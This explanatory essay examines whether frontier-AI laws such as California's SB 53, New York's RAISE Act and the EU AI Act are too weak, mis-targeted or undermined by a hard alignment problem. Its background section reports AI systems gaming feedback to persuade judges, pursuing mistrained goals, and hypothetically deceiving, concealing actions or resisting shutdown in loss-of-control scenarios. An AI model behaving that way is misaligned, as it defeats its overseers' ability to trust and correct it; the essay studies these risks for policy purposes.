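# Whether AI regulation would be toothless, mis-targeted or unable to solve a hard alignment problem

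## What regulation would have to do to make AI safer

AI regulation consists of binding rules that governments impose on people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with harms that older technologies also cause, such as biased hiring, fraud and breaches of privacy. A newer branch deals with the most capable general-purpose models and the possibility that they could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because their operators lose control of them. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about whether regulation would reduce it. The critics among them expect the rules to be too weak to matter, to target the wrong thing, to fail because nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe, or to give power to people who will misuse it.

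Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. Telling the claims apart requires some background on what the danger is supposed to be and what a government can do about it.

### Alignment and the hard alignment problem

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers train a modern model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than programming it line by line, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Second, the system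 may learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to hold before misalignment could lead to a loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that ability, and somebody would have to deploy them where they have the access and permissions to do damage, for instance on cloud computing platforms or in critical infrastructure. A capable system with a goal that its developers did not intend might then produce false information, conceal what it was doing or resist shutdown, since correction would stop it from reaching the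 goal.

Alignment is therefore one route to safety among several. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that sufficient safeguards might also keep an unaligned one under control. They also reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight worrying properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating reflects the quality of the studies, most of which used artificial settings, and is not an estimate of probability. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025. Realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to collect responsibly, so a legislature that waits for it may wait indefinitely.

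The hard alignment problem is the hypothesis that no known method, and none likely to be found in time, would align AI systems much more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, holds roughly this view, though his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned". It then explains why this is limited comfort. Developers can find a fault, correct it and check again as long as a person can read a record of what a system did and tell whether it was acceptable. Once the work becomes too complex for the overseer to follow, nobody can make that judgment reliably, and developers can no longer correct faults this way. A system may also behave well in every situation its developers can check, for reasons that do not carry over to the situations they cannot.

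Hubinger uses a scale from a colleague, Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is very possible and doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. The words "in time" in the definition above matter because an Apollo-sized problem can be solved with a decade and a large budget, but may not be solvable by a company that has eighteen months before a rival's next release.

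Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 survey of the dispute published by Transformer, reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, once put the chance of human extinction from AI at 40–50% and later lowered it to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the general optimism by saying that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

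### The instruments

Companies already take some precautions voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer will assess and limit the dangers of its models. The case for also having laws is that competition pushes companies to take fewer precautions. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher cited by Transformer, thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect it without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that society accepts from nuclear reactors. Private agreements are also limited, because a laboratory can withdraw from a contract just when a great deal of money depends on ignoring it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which itself proposes supervision by contract, concedes that durable oversight of the most powerful systems will require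 legislation.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines four common kinds of statute: disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. The table adds three more that recur in debates about catastrophe, and lists a condition that must be met for each of the seven to work.

| Instrument | What the law requires | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish information about a model, such as test results or safety plans | Somebody reads it and is able to act on it |
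| Registration | Developers give regulators details of qualifying models, sometimes on pain of a ban | The threshold for registering tracks danger |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell the state when something has gone wrong | They notice the event, and there is still time to respond |
| Audits | Outside examiners check a model or company against a rule or standard | The examiners are independent and the standard measures safety |
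| Licensing | Developers meet set criteria before they train or release a model | Somebody can write criteria that separate safe models from unsafe ones |
| Liability | Developers pay for damage that their systems cause | A court can trace the damage, and the company can afford it |
| Limits or bans on training | Developers keep models below a certain size, pause, or stop | Governments can detect large training runs, at home and abroad |

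Actual bills combine these approaches. California's SB 53 requires both disclosure and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, includes transparency, independent evaluation and reporting in its full name (the bill is cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Some proposals are more forceful. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to stop or discourage companies from deploying a model that could well cause a catastrophe, which is close to licensing.

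### Four conditions

An AI regulation, once passed, makes AI safer only if four conditions hold, and each objection to regulation amounts to a claim that one of them does not.

1. The rule binds, so that companies do something they would not otherwise have done. The objection here is that regulation is toothless: it requires too little, or nobody enforces it.
2. The rule covers the activity where the danger arises. Critics who call regulation mis-targeted accept that companies will change their behaviour and say that they will change the wrong part of it. A rule about public release, for example, does nothing about internal deployment, a company's use of a model inside the company.
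3. Compliance lowers the danger. If alignment is hard enough, a company could pass every test and follow every procedure in good faith, and still build a system that nobody can control.
4. The power that the rule creates does not do more harm than it prevents. Two objections belong here. Regulatory capture bends the rules toward the interests of the regulated industry, and abuse of regulatory power turns safety powers to other ends, such as punishing a government's opponents.

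The conditions are close to a test that Guha and colleagues propose for any AI rule, which is whether compliance is feasible and would materially reduce the targeted harm at a feasible cost. Rules can meet one part of the test without the other more often than one might think. Coglianese, in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, holds that the best indicators of a regulation's success nearly always measure the problem it was meant to solve. A count of filed safety reports measures only compliance. Nobody can count averted AI catastrophes, so judging these laws requires reasoning about each condition separately.

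A made-up example shows how they interact. The figures are purely illustrative. Say the risk of catastrophe without regulation is 20%. Companies responsible for 60% of the danger comply with a new rule. The rule covers activities that give rise to half of the danger, and where companies are both covered and compliant, it cuts the danger by 30%. The reduction is then

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.018,

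or 1.8 percentage points, which leaves a risk of 18.2%. None of the inputs is especially gloomy, and the rule still removes less than a tenth of the risk.

| Case | Calculation | Change in risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The rule as described | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Nobody complies | 0.2 × 0 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0 |
| The rule covers none of the danger | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0 × 0.3 | 0 |
| Compliance makes no difference | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0 | 0 |
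| The rule as described, but misuse of the new power adds 2 points | −1.8 + 2 | +0.2 |
| Compliance makes the covered danger 10% worse | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.1) | +0.6 |

Because the factors multiply, a single zero wipes out the benefit however good the others are. Strict enforcement does not rescue a rule about the wrong activity. Harm from misused power works differently: it comes on top, and it can turn a modest success into a net loss. (Adding it in this way assumes that a point of risk from, say, a captured or tyrannical state is as bad as a point of risk from AI. Plenty of people would dispute the exchange rate.)

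The last row differs from the others because it assumes that compliance does damage, for instance by pulling safety researchers off a real problem to satisfy an irrelevant requirement. Better enforcement then makes matters worse, and at full compliance the added risk rises from 0.6 points to 1.0. Critics who think a rule harmful often side with critics who think it merely toothless, but only the second group should want it enforced.

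The compliance figure in this arithmetic has to be weighted by how much of the danger each developer accounts for. If six developers in ten obey but the other four account for 80% of the danger, effective compliance is 20%, and the benefit shrinks to 0.6 points. A hard alignment problem sets the reduction to zero only for rules that work by getting companies to align their systems. Rules that keep AI away from critical infrastructure or stop training altogether could still reduce the danger, because they don't depend on solving alignment.

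### Where the objections come from

Most of the objections had been made by the summer of 2023, soon after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) presented them as four short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In the first, misdirected rules use up the effort of a company's safety staff. In the second, regulators favour whatever the state can easily understand, so established firms get permits and a small safety group does not. In the third, a country regulates so heavily that it disempowers itself while research moves abroad. In the fourth, the rules concentrate power in the companies that push AI capabilities hardest. Some of the stories are deliberately incompatible, but 1a3orn expected more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed. That July, Howard (2023)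 argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of models would probably be ineffective or would concentrate power.

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that governments have poor incentives to deal with dangers that extend beyond their borders and terms of office. Guha and colleagues, writing from the perspective of administrative law, distinguish regulatory mismatch, where a rule fails to address the harm that prompted it, from value conflict, where it serves one public goal at the expense of another. An earlier brief on the same work, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), warned that hurried proposals may "distract, fail, or backfire".

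People who all fear AI can still disagree about regulation. In a reply to Tabarrok, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who put the chance of doom at 10% and those who put it above 80% had been natural allies, but that strong regulation might end the alliance. The worked example shows why. With the other factors unchanged, the rule removes 7.2 points of risk for somebody who starts from 80% and only 0.9 for somebody who starts from 10%. If both expect misuse to add 2 points, the first should support the rule and the second should oppose it, though they disagree only about how dangerous AI is.

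Objections also differ in scope. The claim that a particular rule is bad needs evidence only about that rule, and the natural remedy is to amend it. The claim that any feasible rule would be bad is far stronger. It needs a general mechanism that would spoil every rule a real legislature might pass, and no number of failed examples supplies one. Guha and colleagues make the weaker claim. They find fault with all four of the instruments they examine, but still recommend adverse event reporting and government oversight of third-party audits. Tabarrok comes much closer to the stronger claim, because the bad incentives he describes would also affect well-drafted rules.

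An objection to regulation can also become outdated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 had been at high risk of being ineffective, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

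Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Tabarrok's sharpest critics, shared some of the pessimism about regulation. He wrote that even if he had a large audience, he would not call for more AI regulation in general, because so much of it was open to capture. He wanted specific rules, starting with one requiring developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that no company could build a human-level AI in secret.

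## Laws that ask too little of developers

A law can be toothless because it asks too little, and a company can obey it in full by doing only what it would have done anyway. Weak enforcement is a different failure, in which a law makes real demands but nobody gets companies to meet them. If the danger would stay the same even if every company complied fully, the fault lies in the law's text, and more inspectors or larger fines would not help.

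Compliance records are a poor guide to whether a law requires too little of developers. A year without violations could mean either that a strict law is working or that the law requires nothing. A proven violation is more informative, because it shows that the law required at least one thing a company was not doing.

Critics who say current laws require too little are mostly concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their argument has four steps.

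1. A safety law reduces the danger only if it gets some developer to take a precaution that the developer would otherwise have skipped.
2. The laws that American states have enacted tell developers to describe their precautions and to act as described, but leave the choice of precautions to them.
3. Developers will describe what they already do, or were going to do.
4. They can therefore comply without taking any new precaution.

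Anyone can check step 2 against the statutes. Step 3 is a prediction about companies and is easier to dispute.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

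The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

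A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed the near-final bill, wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

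Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and another writes that its executives will hold a meeting about such a model. Each complies with the law if it does what it wrote, so the second could release the model after the meeting. Developers may also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

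When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The system cards that many companies already publish with their models can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers only have to state details such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must justify the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

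Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. This is the closest the law comes to the rule Kokotajlo wanted, which would make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do. But the summaries go only to the state, and they are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The requirement also covers only assessments a company has made, so a company that does few of them has little to report. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly, within 15 days.

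The whistleblower rules are the clearest exception to step 2. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The danger doesn't have to breach the company's framework, so employees have the same protection whether that framework is weak or strict. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the complaint.

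Anthropic's letter to the legislature in support of SB 53 is good evidence for step 3. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". But it also argued that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. On this view, SB 53 changes little at first but matters more after several years, when a company under pressure would otherwise have dropped a precaution.

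The point is fair, but companies' freedom to rewrite their frameworks limits it. A company that wants to weaken its framework can do so openly, with a paragraph of justification. Having to do so publicly will deter companies that worry about their customers, staff or investors much more than companies that don't.

Holding companies to their own statements also gives them a reason to be vaguer. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A commenter on the explanatory post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that this would encourage companies to avoid the subject altogether. Someone replied that they cannot avoid it completely, because the law forces them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But they can still avoid it in interviews and blog posts, and promise less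 in the framework.

### What legislators gave up

SB 53 succeeds SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Legislators then removed further provisions from SB 53 before passing it. The table compares the abandoned provisions with the final text, using the Assembly committee's analysis.

| Subject | Abandoned provision | SB 53 as passed |
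|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Mandatory in SB 1047, and from 2030 in an earlier SB 53 | Optional |
| Shutdown | SB 1047: developers must be able to shut down the whole system | No duty |
| Dangerous models | SB 1047: no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | Earlier SB 53: $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Power to update who is covered | SB 1047: a new state board. Earlier SB 53: the attorney general | The Department of Technology advises, and the legislature decides |
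| Risk assessments for internal use | Earlier SB 53: public | Confidential summaries |
| Whistleblowers | Earlier SB 53: included contractors | Employees only |

These losses are not all of the same kind. The ban on dangerous releases would have set a standard that the company did not write, so the attorney general could have told a developer that it had followed its own procedures perfectly and still broken the law. Nothing in SB 53 replaces that. The loss of audits makes it harder to know whether companies keep their promises, but it doesn't change what they have to promise. And without rule-making power, the state has to pass a new statute whenever the definition of a covered developer becomes outdated. (Legislators also cut the maximum penalty, which matters for enforcement.)

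In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He also wrote that regulating only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 addresses the objection about stringency but does worse than SB 1047 on the one about size, because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce pointed this out when they asked for amendments.

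The same thing happened elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. Legislatures have mostly enacted duties that leading companies found easy to accept, and if that is how AI laws get passed, step 3 is unsurprising.

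### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened before its text was final. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final text dropped this ban, the mandatory outside audits and the whistleblower protections, and adopted California's revenue threshold. The act is still stricter than California's SB 53 in two respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days, and Dunne (2026) notes that the act also creates an oversight office.

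Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks like those California requires and to have independent auditors examine them every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, in which the state requires honest disclosure and leaves investors to judge the company's merits. On its face, SB 315 gives Illinois no power to decide which models are acceptable.

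The audits therefore mainly address unkept promises. They would catch the developer in the earlier example that promised a meeting and didn't hold it, but they would pass the one that held the meeting and released the model. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, a statement by the Center for American Entrepreneurship, an advocacy group that opposes the mandate, also objects that nobody licenses or certifies AI auditors and that there are no widely recognised standards for them, so their results could be inconsistent or even meaningless. That is a serious problem for the first few years, but it is less clearly a reason to have no audits, because a profession of AI auditors is unlikely to develop before anyone has to hire them.

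The European Union's AI Act requires more on paper. CSIS lists four duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. On mitigation, California only requires developers to describe their approach. European regulators could in principle find a company's safeguards inadequate even if it had described them accurately. The European duties also start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can extend them to smaller models.

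The EU's act is vague about how much mitigation is enough, and how much it demands in practice depends on this. The details are in a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign. Signatories agree to outside evaluations, but a company can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Signatories also have to consider societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, and report the most urgent incidents within two days. Companies that don't sign still have the four legal duties, but without the Code's guidance on how to fulfil them.

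California's SB 1047, the most demanding text in this comparison, never became law. It would have required a shutdown capability and placed duties on companies that supply computing power, neither of which Europe ever considered. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also asked companies for promises. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models whose risks are unacceptable. As written, this pledge is stronger than anything in SB 53, which does not require developers to withhold a model. But each company decides which risks are unacceptable and faces no legal consequence for changing its mind.

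Companies' record so far is poor. CSIS cites a Project Midas tracker that grades companies on how well they have kept the Seoul commitments. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. SaferAI rated companies' published safety frameworks and gave the best company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. These ratings come from groups that want stricter rules, and the scoring involves judgement. But even on a generous reading, most companies did less than they promised in Seoul. A law that holds companies to such promises might change their behaviour more than step 3 predicts, provided they don't weaken the promises first.

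In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model generally because the model could find security vulnerabilities, and offered it only to selected organisations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently. The federal government did have some power over access, and on June 12 it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. That rule restricted who could use the models but did not require any developer to show that a model was safe.

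After Mythos, the White House briefly considered going further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of models with major security implications only after they had been "proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release. Five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such tests can give officials early warning of a dangerous capability, but companies can still release the model.

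### Federal preemption

The state laws may not last, because Congress can override ("preempt") them and has considered doing so since 2025. Congress dropped an early attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported the following June that states had kept legislating.

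The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still enforcing the standards.

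The federal duties in the draft are much like SB 53's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish frameworks covering thresholds, security, incidents and internal use. The draft is stricter than California's law on audits, which the largest laboratories would undergo twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Californians who think SB 53 is too weak would gain something from this. The main loss would be rules that states have not yet written. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turns the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". If a state found in 2027 that published frameworks were useless, it could not require developers to withhold dangerous models until the three-year freeze ended.

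Federal preemption could also weaken existing duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their mandatory audits during negotiation, and a federal bill could lose its audits the same way but keep the clause that overrides state laws. SB 53 takes a safer approach to incident reports, letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's only if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress could write the same condition into a national law.

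OpenAI has proposed a similar bargain, which it calls "reverse federalism". As the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it, Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. In 2023 the company had advocated licensing for powerful models.

The draft has not become law. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and in July its sponsors' ideas reappeared in the narrower, stand-alone FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The fight over preemption was still going on in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought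 a federal standard was possible.

### The case for beginning with disclosure

Defenders of these laws can accept nearly all of this and reply that the laws require little on purpose. Their approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence. It argues that governments that act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing the evidence. Companies know most about their models, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check what they say. Legislators can then write stricter rules with a better idea of what works.

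On this view, step 1 of the argument against these laws is too narrow. A law that adds no precautions can still reduce the danger if it leads to a better law later. The Californian experts drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. A duty to disclose internal research would not have made cigarettes safer, but it could have brought forward the rules that did reduce smoking.

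Detailed rules can also go wrong quickly. An earlier version of the RAISE Act singled out models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators were probably reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The rule would have missed a small, dangerous model made another way, and the final text leaves distillation out. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

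This is a good argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into a statute, but a much weaker one for some of the cuts that California made. A legislature can require an outside audit without knowing which safeguards work best, and the experts' own report had emphasised independent evaluation. The audits in the earlier version of SB 53 would not have begun until 2030, leaving several years to train auditors and agree on standards. Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

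Weak rules can become entrenched too. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", after which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards the same narrow disclosure duties. A legislature that copies a neighbour's light rules for consistency has learned nothing from the evidence those rules produced.

Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but don't consider it sufficient. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. But they have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, co-led the group that devised it and has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services. These ties are a reason to judge the approach by its results,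 some of which will be visible soon.

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of covered models and developers. The information on incidents and whistleblowers will be anonymized and aggregated. Because only a handful of companies are covered, the reports could have too little detail for legislators to tell what went wrong. If the first reports are that thin and nobody fixes them, the laws are not producing usable evidence.

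If "trust but verify" is working, the frameworks should also become more specific as companies learn more, and outsiders should be able to compare them. If the frameworks become vaguer with each revision, or if Illinois's auditors approve strict and empty ones alike and no legislature responds, then step 3 was right and publicity did not make up for the problem it describes.

The reply depends most on legislators acting on what they learn. Illinois added an audit requirement less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, faster than critics of disclosure might have expected. But the Illinois legislature was willing to go further than other states, and a federal cap on state rules would remove that option while the evidence was still coming in. Defenders of "trust but verify" therefore have more reason than most to oppose preemption, unless the federal law can be tightened as quickly as the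 evidence arrives.

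## Rules that are not enforced

A demanding law has little effect if companies can ignore it without being penalized. Weak enforcement is harder to document than weak wording, because violations that no authority discovers go unrecorded. If a regulator has never issued a fine, companies may be complying, or the regulator may not be checking whether they are.

### When breaking a rule pays

The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), in which the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare costs and benefits. Applied to a company, the reasoning gives a simple condition. A company that only counts costs complies when

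p × F > g,

where p is the chance that an authority catches and penalises it, F is the penalty, and g is what the company saves by breaking the rule.

A company pays a penalty only if somebody notices the violation, the authority takes up the case, and the authority wins. If the chances of these are 30%, 50% and 67%, p is only about 10%. F is the penalty a court would probably impose, which is often well below the maximum. A fine at the end of four years of litigation also deters less than one due next month. The saving g includes both the cost of the skipped work and the value of the time saved. For a frontier developer, time may be the largest part, because a model that goes on sale before a rival's can earn far more than the safety tests would have cost.

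The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets fines by severity, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. According to Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue.

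The European Union can impose much larger fines than California. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine.

The table shows how likely a penalty must be before a company that considers only costs would comply, assuming one violation and the maximum fine.

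| Saving from breaking the rule | Chance needed with a $1 million fine | Chance needed with a $2 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 0.005% |
| $1 million | 100% | 0.05% |
| $10 million | No chance is high enough | 0.5% |
| $100 million | No chance is high enough | 5% |

A precaution that reduced Anthropic's sales by 1% for one day would cost it about $1.8 million in revenue. On these assumptions, SB 53 could not deter a company from skipping that precaution even if the state caught every violation.

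Both maximum penalties are less definite than they look. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a court could treat ignoring a framework for a month as one violation or as many. The EU calculates its maximum from the previous financial year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, its annual turnover would be $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million.

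SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't.

Taken literally, Becker's condition predicts that no large developer would let SB 53 constrain it. But companies sometimes give up revenue for safety when no fine would explain it. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model that it said "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026). A developer with a reputation for recklessness could lose customers and staff, losses that F doesn't include.

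Nor do injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. At about the same time, Florida's attorney general asked a court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). A developer forced to stop work for a month could lose far more than $1 million. The timing of this request also makes the Astra decision hard to interpret, since OpenAI had reason to worry about courts as well as customers.

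The condition also leaves out personal liability, so the simple model may overstate deterrence. SB 53 penalises only the company, which means shareholders bear the fine even though executives decide whether to break the rule. American securities law deals with this problem by making chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for a wilfully false certification.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

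The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice given California a chance to enforce SB 53. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed that this one could not. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

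When a law holds companies to their own promises, ambiguous wording makes violations harder to prove, because the company that wrote the promise can argue about what it meant.

In September 2026, OpenAI was accused of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with precautions to match. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tiers for any of them.

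OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cybersecurity risk. It said the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so it cannot fill that gap.

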